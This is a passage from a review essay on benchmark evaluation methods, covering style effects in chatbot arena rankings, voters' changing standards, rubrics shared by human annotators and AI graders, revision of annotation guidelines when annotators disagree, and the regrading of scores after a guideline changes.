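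The correction can be too large or too small. Some long answers win because they are padded and others because they are more complete, but the style term includes both effects. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and say randomised trials are needed.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked whether such corrections bring rankings closer to capability. They analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After accounting for length, language and which model wrote the answer, they found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 53%. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds.

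These effects are small in a single vote, but over thousands of votes they add up in favour of models that use heavy formatting. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The arena's public leaderboard uses its own correction, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first in July 2026.

The corrected rankings did not match independent benchmarks any better than the raw ranking did. Across the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, though none of the differences was statistically clear. They recommend publishing both rankings, since the votes alone aren't enough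 to tell whether good formatting is a distraction or part of a good answer.

The influence of style also varies with how people use a model. Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single question, but 3% higher odds in those with several turns. Users chose whether to continue, so the longer exchange may not have caused the difference. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that style had different effects on answers from search tools than on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site left its style correction off for the new search ranking. A correction estimated in one setting may be wrong in another.

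### Voters' standards change

Another problem with unguided voting is that people's standards can change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes that Chatbot Arena collected between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

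Chen and colleagues used internet addresses to follow individual voters. The share also rose by 1.9 points a month among votes from the same address, so new, more critical visitors do not fully explain the increase. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and it appeared even among easy English prompts. They did not have the text of the prompts, so they can't rule out subtler changes in them. Their preferred explanation is that better models raised people's expectations.

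Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Unguided voters can therefore produce comparable rankings even when their idea of an acceptable answer changes. Over the whole period, Arena's models improved greatly, but the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so someone tracking only that share could have concluded that AI had made no progress.

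Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that arenas keep some unchanged models, or preferably some fixed prompts and answers, in circulation as references. Whether to use the adjusted figure depends on the question. A company that wants to satisfy today's users, for example, needs the unadjusted figure because it reflects what those users find acceptable now.

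### Designs that combine both

Some arenas add a little standardisation. *SocialArena* (2026), which compares models at role-playing, gives annotators detailed criteria and makes them justify every preference. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. The criteria may have helped annotators disregard length, but the winning and losing answers differed by an average of only 14 tokens (words or parts of words), so there was little difference in length to influence them.

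*RSI Arena* (2026) kept voting open but counted a vote only if the person had had enough time to read both answers. This and other checks left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, but off-topic answers are easy to spot, so a voter could pass and still skim two plausible answers. Such checks remove some careless votes without telling people what to value.

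Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a design closer to everyday use. People chat with a model as usual and sometimes get two answers to compare. The interface then encourages them to switch to the winning model, so they are choosing a model they may go on to use. But this setting also introduces differences unrelated to the text, such as loading time, which Scale AI corrects for along with length and formatting.

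For any of these designs, Chen and colleagues recommend asking which answer in each pair is better and whether each one is acceptable. The first question gives a fairly stable ranking, and the second shows whether the winner is good enough to use. The second question adds little work when the annotator has already read both answers, and with it GDPval would not have needed a second group of experts to review GPT-5's losing work.

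The most informative design would apply both kinds of grading to the same sample of work. METR came close, but it changed the grader and the standard at the same time, replacing tests that check behaviour with people who also care about style. Further comparisons on the same code changes would separate the parts of the gap:

| Comparison | What the difference would mainly show |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, and maintainers asked only whether the change works | Faults that the tests miss |
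| Maintainers asked whether the change works, and maintainers asked whether they would accept it | The project's additional standards |
| Acceptance before and after one round of feedback | The value of letting the model revise |
| Two maintainers asked the same question about the same change | Differences between reviewers |

Different maintainers should answer the two questions in the second row, because a maintainer who has just said that a change works may feel some pressure to accept it. Changes should be assigned to the maintainers at random.

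Expert grading is too expensive to use on every item. GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess work on a task they had not graded before. A benchmark could give every item a standardised score and have experts review a random sample to estimate how many passing answers people would accept. It would need a separate sample for each model. METR found considerably more quality problems in GPT-5's code than in the Claude models' code, so applying the same discount to every model would have overstated GPT-5's performance.

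## Rubrics shared by human annotators and AI graders

Benchmark makers usually accept an AI grader if its labels match those of human annotators. The annotators' instructions therefore determine which labels the grader has to match, and a grader that reproduces those labels will repeat any mistake in the instructions.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much an AI grader's agreement with humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval dataset. One AI grader's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowd workers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, and making the AI grader 64 times larger did not close the gap. A researcher who would have rejected this grader based on the crowd workers'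 ratings might have accepted it based on the experts'.

### Editing only the AI grader's rubric

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tests how changes to a rubric affect an AI grader's agreement with people. It distinguishes between holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgement, such as how good an essay is, and analytic rubrics, which ask for a separate judgement on each criterion, such as the essay's ideas, organisation and word choice.

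The study used school essays on three topics and five language models' outputs for 50 instructions. Three experts had given each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it met specific requirements, such as describing every chapter in a list. The AI graders were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 models that are now far behind the best.

Some comparisons kept the type of rubric the same and changed who used it (a person or an AI grader). Others kept the grader and changed the type of rubric. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at whether two graders put pairs of items in the same order. Without ties, it is

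$$
\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}
$$

where *C* is the number of pairs that both graders put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means that they order 75% of pairs the same way. (The study used a version that also handles ties.) An AI grader that gives every essay one point less than people do can still have a tau of 1. Tau is therefore suitable for checking rankings, but it won't reveal that an AI grader is too harsh, which would lower a benchmark's published scores.

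These are some of the results, with the word-choice figures coming from persuasive essays:

| Change to the AI grader's instructions | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice: ask about each criterion in a separate request | 0.439 to 0.452 | 0.527 to 0.547 |
| Word choice: then add examples and context | 0.452 to 0.554 | 0.547 to 0.507 |
| Following instructions: ask each yes/no question in a separate request | 0.167 to 0.464 | 0.166 to 0.445 |
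| Following instructions: then add examples | 0.464 to 0.471 | 0.445 to 0.426 |
| Following instructions, overall score: add three examples | 0.536 to 0.585 | 0.470 to 0.578 |

Only the changes in the first three rows were statistically significant. Asking each question in a separate request made the most difference to the yes/no questions, because the AI graders said "yes" too readily when they got all the questions at once. Examples and context helped GPT-4o with word choice but made Llama worse. The study introduced both at once, so it can't show which was responsible.

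Explanations may be part of what makes examples useful. Huynh and colleagues cut the number of examples in the original holistic essay rubrics from between 10 and 18 to three. This lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people on the two topics whose examples came with explanations, but raised it slightly on the third, whose examples had none.

Analytic rubrics did not consistently produce higher agreement than holistic ones. On the instruction-following task, both AI graders did better with the overall score than with the separate questions. But yes/no answers produce many more ties than a five-point scale, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

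The human labels stayed fixed in all of these comparisons because Huynh and colleagues took them from existing datasets, and the annotators never saw the edited rubrics. A higher tau therefore means that an AI grader using the edited rubric more closely reproduced the labels people had made under the original. It does not show that people would find the edited rubric clearer or agree more when using it. People might also label differently under the edited rubric, just as examples changed how many words annotators marked in film reviews.

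A higher tau also doesn't show that the labels measure the right thing. The holistic instructions for persuasive essays were to disregard spelling, punctuation and grammar, because the students had written a first draft in 45 minutes. An AI grader that learned to follow this rule more closely would agree more with the human scores but be less useful to an employer who cares about spelling.

Agreement was also higher on items that were clearer to people. On the overall scores for following instructions, GPT-4o without examples had a tau of 0.79 where all three experts agreed, 0.56 where two did and 0.22 where none did. Some of that fall occurs because the average of three different scores on a five-point scale always lies between 2 and 4, which leaves less room for clear differences between items. Still, an AI grader will look better if its validation sample contains few ambiguous cases.

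### Making a rubric clearer to AI graders

When several AI graders disagree about a rubric clause, the clause may be ambiguous. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether rewriting such clauses improves grading. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation began.

An editor model first split each rubric into short clauses, which five AI graders applied to a sample of items. For each quality the rubric covered, the editor then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, up to half of the clauses and at most five. It used the disputed items and the graders' reasons but no human labels. If the sample contained clear passes and clear failures, the new clause included examples of both.

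Almost any rewriting might raise agreement, for instance by adding examples. Han and Kim therefore had the same editor rewrite an equal number of the other clauses, chosen at random, as a control. If rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement more, the choice of clauses must have mattered.

The study used SummEval, HealthBench (medical conversations that physicians judged) and USR (chatbot replies that people rated). The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses.

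| Dataset | Agreement between AI graders, compared with original rubric | Agreement between AI graders, compared with random-clause control | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns show changes in Krippendorff's alpha. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset (Kendall's tau for SummEval), so its rows are not comparable with one another. Only the two gains in agreement between AI graders on SummEval met the study's criteria for an effect.

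On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting random clauses did not. Agreement with the expert ratings did not change detectably (95% confidence interval −0.037 to +0.021), though a small loss or gain remains possible. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, affecting 15% of the items, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

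The bridge example shows how AI graders can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Suppose the rubric says that dates must be right, and three of five AI graders accept "March 1987" for "May 1987" while two reject it. Four of the ten possible pairs of graders agree. If the editor adds that the right year is enough, all five accept the answer and all ten pairs agree, but the majority verdict is the same as before. If the experts rejected the answer, that verdict is still wrong, and the graders no longer have a disagreement that might prompt someone to check.

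Without human labels, the editor could not tell which reading the experts held. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between AI graders to find unclear clauses, then consulting a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Their results may not apply to every panel, since the editor and three of the five AI graders were Claude models and may have interpreted the rubric similarly.

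Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, where five AI graders and three people rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Ratings of how natural the language was had an average correlation of 0.36 between two AI graders and between two people, but only 0.21 between an AI grader and a person. Ratings of whether the answer met checkable requirements of the task had a correlation of 0.42 between an AI grader and a person, close to the 0.47 between two people. A shared rubric seems to bring AI graders' ratings closer to people's when it leaves less to personal judgement.

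Disagreement among human annotators can also make it hard to tell whether the humans or the AI graders are wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI graders agreed with each other more than three people did when judging how comprehensive legal analyses were (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Each AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score. This is not good evidence that the AI graders were wrong, because an average of scores from people who barely agree is a poor target.

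### Rubrics written by people and by models

Han and Kim edited existing rubrics, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics from different sources. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. For each instruction, experts wrote between two and ten yes/no checks without seeing the answers. In a small test, two people judged 100 randomly chosen pairs using either the experts' rubrics or ones written by Gemini, and Gemini judged the same pairs.

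| Who judged the pairs | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Random guessing would give 50%. People using the model-written rubrics did worse than Gemini using the human-written ones, so in this test the rubric mattered more than who applied it.

One instruction in the benchmark is to work out the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires asking for the rate, while a model-written one checks the arithmetic. An answer that assumes 3% loses under the human-written rubric but wins under the model-written one. The benchmark labels it the worse answer, although some users might prefer a rough estimate with a stated assumption. Accuracy on such items only measures agreement with the label.

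The 92% would mean little if annotators had used the human-written rubrics to make those labels. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) makes its labels in a similar way for questions without a checkable answer. A language model scores the responses with an expert-written rubric, annotators check the resulting preferences against the same rubric, and the researchers keep only the pairs on which they agree. The rubric would do well on these pairs even if it left out something that lawyers value.

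RubricBench is less circular, because its pairs come from existing preference datasets and their labels appear to predate the rubrics. But the choice of pairs may have favoured the human-written rubrics. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including some where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, and some where AI graders had reasoned badly. Model-written rubrics that reward length, formatting or confidence would do worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones. Without any rubric, the AI grader DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the right answer only 38.8% of the time on the full benchmark, well below chance.

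The gap of 31 percentage points is too large to be explained by sampling error, even with only 100 pairs. It is good evidence that a poor rubric can mislead capable people on difficult pairs, but it does not show how much worse model-written rubrics are in general. The same two people used both kinds of rubric, so remembering a pair could have influenced their second judgement of it.

A better test would use labels that don't depend on either rubric. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer by deliberately varying the quality of the answers. They told a language model to write legal work that was excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. For each task, practising lawyers either scored the answers with an expert-written rubric or chose the better of two.

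The lawyers chose the version meant to be better in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but their rubric scores favoured it in only 54.2%, counting ties as half. AI graders also did better with direct comparisons than with rubrics. Both groups used the same expert-written rubrics, which were poor at detecting a difference the researchers had deliberately introduced.

The better versions were usually longer, which complicates this result. Yang and colleagues estimate that, in direct comparisons, about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better versions was associated with length. If all of that were bias, the 66.9% would fall to roughly 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. But a longer legal memo may be better because it covers more exceptions. The rubrics also came from an earlier benchmark, so they may have rewarded qualities other than those the researchers varied.

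### Identical or tailored instructions

When people and AI graders get identical instructions, readers can consult one document to learn what the score means. Sharing instructions also removes one source of disagreement. Li, Papay and Klinger found that models' answers are generally closer to people's when both get the same wording.

Human guidelines can work well for models with little adaptation. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), models marked diseases and other terms in medical abstracts. Their F1 scores combine the share of correct terms they found with the share of their marks that were right. On one dataset, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a minimal prompt and 0.73 with the human annotators' guidelines almost unchanged. Tailoring the guidelines to the model's errors raised this only to 0.76, and the gains on other datasets were also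 small. But the revisions drew on just ten documents, and marking medical terms leaves less room for judgement than grading an essay.

The main argument for tailoring is that people and models don't get the same information from the same text. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that people absorb feedback during training, while a model needs that material written out. For example, the developers who checked SWE-bench first took a test with detailed feedback. An AI grader given only their written instructions would miss what they learned from that feedback.

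People and models may also interpret the same words differently. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI graders were stricter than experts about whether an answer met a rubric's criteria. When the experts said an answer did not meet them, the AI graders agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also rejected some answers that the experts accepted. The researchers think the two groups probably treated partly met criteria differently.

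Sometimes a rubric's form needs to change but its standard does not. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user follow-up questions. When Han and Kim tested an answer containing only such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, but recorded the criterion as met. Clearer output options might fix this.

The best compromise is probably to give human annotators and AI graders the same standard but tailor how it is presented. An AI grader can receive one criterion at a time, or extra text that replaces the annotators' training. But the definitions and the rulings on ambiguous cases should be the same for both. The type of question should also be the same, because asking about individual features can produce different labels from asking for an overall verdict. The answer options should match too, since Guerdan and colleagues found that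 forced choice can distort the comparison between people and AI graders.

Suppose someone tailors an AI grader's rubric by adding "accept an answer with the right year", because most of the human labels fit that rule. The AI grader now has a rule the annotators never saw, and labels from annotators who required the month look like mistakes. If the benchmark's makers want the new rule, they should also give it to the annotators and have them relabel the affected items. They should also test the tailored rubric on labels they did not use to write it, since it may simply reproduce the annotators' errors.

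### What agreement under a shared rubric shows

High agreement under a shared rubric shows that people and the AI grader give similar labels when given the same rules. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour by AI systems, the AI grader agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.71 and 0.76, respectively). In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research integrity, three people labelled 1,000 responses using the AI graders' rubric, and kappa between pairs of them was 0.85 to 0.89.

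These figures, like agreement between people, do not show that the rubrics are right. *EUDAIMONIA*'s annotators checked each response for only one violation, chosen in advance, so their agreement can't show whether the benchmark misses other kinds of harm.

High agreement does not prove that the AI grader followed the rubric, either. Very good answers pass and very bad ones fail under almost any reasonable rubric, so an AI grader can match many human labels by relying on its general impression. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) altered criteria so that the correct verdict changed. One AI grader correctly changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases and another in 32.2%. Most of the time, they still reported a violation. Benchmark makers could run a similar check by reversing a few criteria in their validation sample.

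To test the rubric itself, researchers need labels from people who have not used it:

| What people used | What the AI grader used | What high agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric | The same rubric | People and the AI grader label items consistently under these rules |
| The rubric | A tailored version | The tailored version reproduces labels made with the original |
| Their own working standards | The rubric | The rubric captures much of what these people value |

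In the last case, people will also disagree with one another, so researchers should have several people label the same items and compare how much the AI grader agrees with them to how much they agree with each other.

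## How guidelines are revised when annotators disagree

Benchmark makers can seldom foresee every ambiguous case when they write guidelines. They usually try out a draft on a few items, look at where annotators disagree, and revise it before the main grading begins. Suppose the draft says only that a correct answer agrees with the reference, and one pilot item is the bridge question, with "March 1987" as the answer and "May 1987" as the reference. The revision could go like this:

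1. The makers choose about 50 answers for a pilot, including some that look hard to grade.
2. Three annotators label them independently. Two accept "March 1987" and one rejects it.
3. The makers sort the disagreements by asking for reasons. All three annotators had noticed the wrong month, so nobody made a slip. The guidelines don't say whether the month matters.
4. The makers add a rule: "If the reference gives a month, an answer that names a different month is incorrect."
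5. The annotators relabel every pilot answer, including those they had agreed on. They had all accepted "April 1990" for "June 1990", which is now incorrect.
6. The annotators label a fresh sample. One answer gives "spring 1987" for "May 1987". It names no month, so the new rule doesn't cover it, and they disagree again.

The makers can then add another rule or decide that answers like "spring 1987" are too rare to matter. The sample must be fresh because the annotators remember the rulings on the pilot items. It should also contain enough of the cases that the new rule covers. If 3% of answers have the right year and the wrong month, a random sample of 100 will include about three of them, too few to test the rule.

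*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises that two rounds are usually enough and recommends a kappa of at least 0.8 before the main annotation, but progress is often less smooth. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), three annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in four sets of 36 to 40 tweets. After the first set, annotators had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. After the second, the guidelines defined which political claims counted. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.018 in the first set to 0.454 in the third, then fell to 0.310 in the fourth.

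Pastor and Oostdijk found that one annotator's work had deteriorated in streaks, and left that person out of the final project. But this annotator and one of the others agreed well on the fourth set (kappa of 0.746), so the streaks may not fully explain the fall in agreement. Chance also matters with so few items. If two annotators agree on 75% of 40 tweets, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

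In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), agreement fell less after training. Two annotators classified psychological defence mechanisms in conversations, and their kappa went from 0.667 in the last of four training rounds to 0.639 in the main work. Both saw the same suggestions from a program during the main work, which may have raised their agreement.

### Why only some disagreements need a new rule

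Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that annotation teams choose the wrong remedy when they treat every disagreement as an annotator's error. The table adapts their classification:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator misreads "March" as "May" | Correct the label, and retrain the annotator if it keeps happening |
| Gap in the guidelines | No rule says whether the month must match | Add a rule or an example |
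| Missing information | The question doesn't say which of a town's two bridges it means | Add the detail or remove the item |
| Difference of view | Annotators disagree about whether a reply is tactful | Keep the individual labels, or choose one standard and state it |

A new rule won't stop annotators from misreading a month, and the extra text may make slips more likely. If information is missing, a rule such as "assume the older bridge" would make annotators agree without making their labels more accurate.

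Having annotators label the same item again some weeks later can help identify slips, because a slip probably won't recur but a firm opinion should. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers that found only 56 reporting this kind of check. The check can't distinguish a gap in the guidelines from a difference of opinion, because an annotator may fill the same gap in the same way each time. To tell those two apart, the benchmark's makers have to ask whether a clearer rule would settle the disagreement or whether the answer depends on personal judgement.

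Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend asking this during the pilot. They call disagreement "noise" when it hides an item's true label and "signal" when it reflects people's different beliefs and experiences.

A case study by Kraus and Kroll shows how to use disagreement without trying to eliminate it. A technology company was choosing between two guardrail classifiers, programs that stop unsuitable questions from reaching a language model. The researchers ran both on 7,795 questions that people had written to be controversial or about values. The classifiers gave the same result for 87% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.09 because both let most questions through. Model 2 alone flagged 988 questions, and Model 1 alone flagged 23.

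Kraus and Kroll then took 50 of the 988 questions and asked 80 people resembling the company's users whether each one called for a subjective or value-based response. About 16 people answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" for each question. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. The researchers kept the definitions despite the low agreement. They averaged the answers, found that most questions leaned towards "yes", and chose Model 2, the stricter classifier.

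This is sensible if the company wants to know what its users think, but the evidence for Model 2 is limited. People judged whether a question called for an opinion, not whether the company should block it. The sample also left out the 6,720 questions that both classifiers let through, so it can't show what they both missed. Averaging also loses information, since eight "yes" and eight "no" answers have the same average as 16 "maybe" answers. Some of the disagreement may have been noise, if people understood the definitions differently.

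### Discussing disagreements until everyone agrees

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) argue in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* that if a dataset is supposed to give one right answer per item, any remaining disagreement shows that the task or guidelines need work. In their procedure, annotators agree on the key concepts, label independently and then discuss each disagreement. They correct slips on the spot. If the guidelines were unclear, they return to the guidelines, and if they had different background knowledge, they return to the definitions. If they read a text differently, they try to persuade one another with reasons. Oortwijn and colleagues advise against settling disputes by majority vote because this hides faults in the task.

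In one test, annotators judged whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine contained evidence of his views on knowledge. Some paragraphs only described other philosophers' views, so the annotators added a rule that these did not count. Discussion raised agreement, measured by kappa, from 0.65 to 1. In another test, on articles about the history of philosophy, kappa was 0.71 before discussion. The annotators traced 62% of their disagreements to someone labelling similar items inconsistently, 21% to an unclear task or guidelines, 10% to differences in expertise and 7% to simple mistakes. Most of these disagreements therefore required correcting a label rather than adding a rule.

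The final kappa of 1 is weak evidence that the guidelines work, because the annotators kept talking until they agreed. They also judged the cause of each disagreement themselves, and an annotator who lost the argument may be willing to call their original label inconsistent. The evidence would be stronger if newcomers could reproduce the labels from the written guidelines alone. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, requires annotators to apply written instructions while working independently.

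In *Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic social media posts containing a word for anxiety into six categories, such as personal distress, political worry and humour. Two reviewers then settled a final label for every post. As a check on the guidelines, a newcomer who had only the guidelines and the posts labelled a random sample of 200 and matched the final label on 60.5% of them. With only one newcomer, it is unclear whether the guidelines or the newcomer caused the mismatches, but the result suggests that the written guidelines left out some of what the reviewers had agreed on.

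### Recording which clause an annotator used

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that annotators record the guideline clause that applies to an item instead of its label. The researchers convert clauses to labels afterwards, and the annotators don't see the conversion table. For the bridge answer, an annotator would record "names a different month", and the makers would separately decide that this means "incorrect". To give half a point instead, the makers could later change one entry in the table without asking anyone to relabel the answers. To treat near misses differently from larger errors, they could start with the answers recorded under that clause.

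Ruggeri and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 news sentences, which annotators had to classify as subjective or objective using 12 clauses. One pair of annotators recorded labels and another recorded clauses, in two batches of 100:

| | Ordinary labels | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the labels, by batch | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
| Alpha for the clauses, by batch | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
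| Average time per batch | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

The clause method took much longer and did not improve agreement on the labels, though only two people used each method, so the differences could come from the people. It did expose disagreements that ordinary labels would have hidden. In 66 of the 115 cases where the pair chose different clauses, both clauses led to the same label. If the makers revised one of those clauses, the two annotators could end up with different labels. The extra time may be easier to justify for a pilot than for a whole benchmark.

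### Sending experts the cases that divide AI models

Because experts' time is expensive, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to find the cases most worth experts' attention. Two education experts had written guidelines for classifying what tutors do in mathematics lessons, with 29 types of action and a "none" option. Six models from different companies used the first version to classify 6,595 tutor remarks. The researchers then used the remarks on which the models disagreed most to gather the experts' input in three ways, and a language model used this input to revise the guidelines.

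To compare the versions, the same six models applied each one to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled. The table shows the best result for each method:

| Version of the guidelines | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | Not reported separately |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts checked the language model's revisions | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
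| Experts answered questions about the disagreements | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours, including labelling |

The language model's own revisions probably did little because the model could identify the two competing labels but not which one the experts wanted. Labels with reasons supplied that information. The gain was largest for the types of action on which the models had disagreed most.

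The study does not show that three hours of work can replace six months, because the experts had finished the six-month project before they began the shorter tasks and already knew the difficult cases well. They also did the tasks in the same order, with labelling last. The study compared instructions for AI models, and human annotators might do better with the experts' own version. The experts did not revisit a label once they had agreed on it, even if the guidelines later changed, so some test labels may follow old rules, which would count against the final guidelines.

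This method can also miss gaps. If all six models misread a rule in the same way, they won't disagree, and the experts won't see the case. Having the experts review a random sample of remarks on which the models agree would help catch such errors.

### The risk of too much agreement

The main objection to repeated revision is that it can produce agreement on the wrong standard. Kraus and Kroll repeat a warning about researchers who classified violence on television and focused on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

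Revision can also write one group's view into the benchmark. The people who discuss the pilot decide which readings seem reasonable. The study of four guidelines for identifying arguments found that even neutral wording can favour one group. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave the same answer on 62% of items when judging whether a text was stigmatising. In the next round, with one newcomer and two returning annotators, this fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, and the others in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the guidelines, or the others may have come to share a narrow idea of stigma. These percentages don't show which explanation is right, and using a majority vote would mean assuming that the newcomer was wrong.

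Treating all disagreement as error would often be a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the items, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

Testing the rules on held-out items can help show whether they fit more than the pilot. *Recovering Patient Journeys* (2022), for example, excluded the items used to train annotators from its final dataset of medical tweets. But if the same people label the held-out items, they will bring their shared assumptions with them. New annotators, preferably from groups that were absent from the discussion, make the test stronger.

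Publishing each version of the guidelines lets outsiders see which view the benchmark's makers chose and argue against it. Keeping individual labels also lets outsiders recalculate the results with a different aggregation rule. The makers should save the labels annotators gave before any discussion.

The guidelines for individual labels can still contain gaps that nobody noticed. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) refined its guidelines on about 50 items, then collected five independent labels for each item in the main dataset. All five labels were different on only about 1% of items, which the researchers take as evidence that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. This is weak evidence, because a gap with two plausible readings, like the one in the bridge example, would split annotators between two labels, not five.

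### Comparing scores from before and after a revision

A revised rule can make progress look like decline. Suppose a benchmark used to accept any answer with the right year, and model A from the earlier example scored 85. The makers now require the month to match too, and a new model scores 80. Model A would score only 70 under the new rule, so the new model is ten points better. To compare the two fairly, the makers need to grade both models' answers under the same version of the rule.

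Relabelling only the disputed items takes less work but may miss errors in items on which annotators agreed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) considered it impractical to relabel its whole dataset after refining the guidelines, so it focused on items where an AI model disagreed with the original label. When Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed the 511 posts on which both annotators had agreed, they changed 120 of the labels (23.5%). Almost half of these changes moved posts from "not interpretable" to political worry because of a rule about news reports. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend revisiting all labels after refining a key term, since earlier agreement may have depended on the old meaning.

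Even a small change to the guidelines can affect many labels. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms, did not label "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but its final guidelines do. A model that marked the word correctly under the final rule would lose points wherever labels from the first version remained. After three changes to its guidelines, *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) revised the labels on 500 summaries of clinical trials to match.

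Revising the criteria can also change the order of models. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined an automatically graded benchmark of customer-service agents that had changed its criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to 800 saved attempts changed 77 results, some to pass and others to fail. Changes in models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places.

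Regrading can introduce errors. On the same benchmark's telecom tasks, Liu found that a program misidentified four files of saved attempts and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. Benchmark makers should keep the old scores and check a sample of the changes by hand. If regrading everything is too expensive, they can grade a random sample of each model's old answers under both versions to estimate how much the revision changed that model's score.

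Readers can use a public version history to see which scores are comparable. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, states that scores can be compared only within the same version or with later versions that only added models. When *AusClinBench* corrected its reference answer to a question about rheumatic fever, it adopted a new version number and rescored the models' saved replies.
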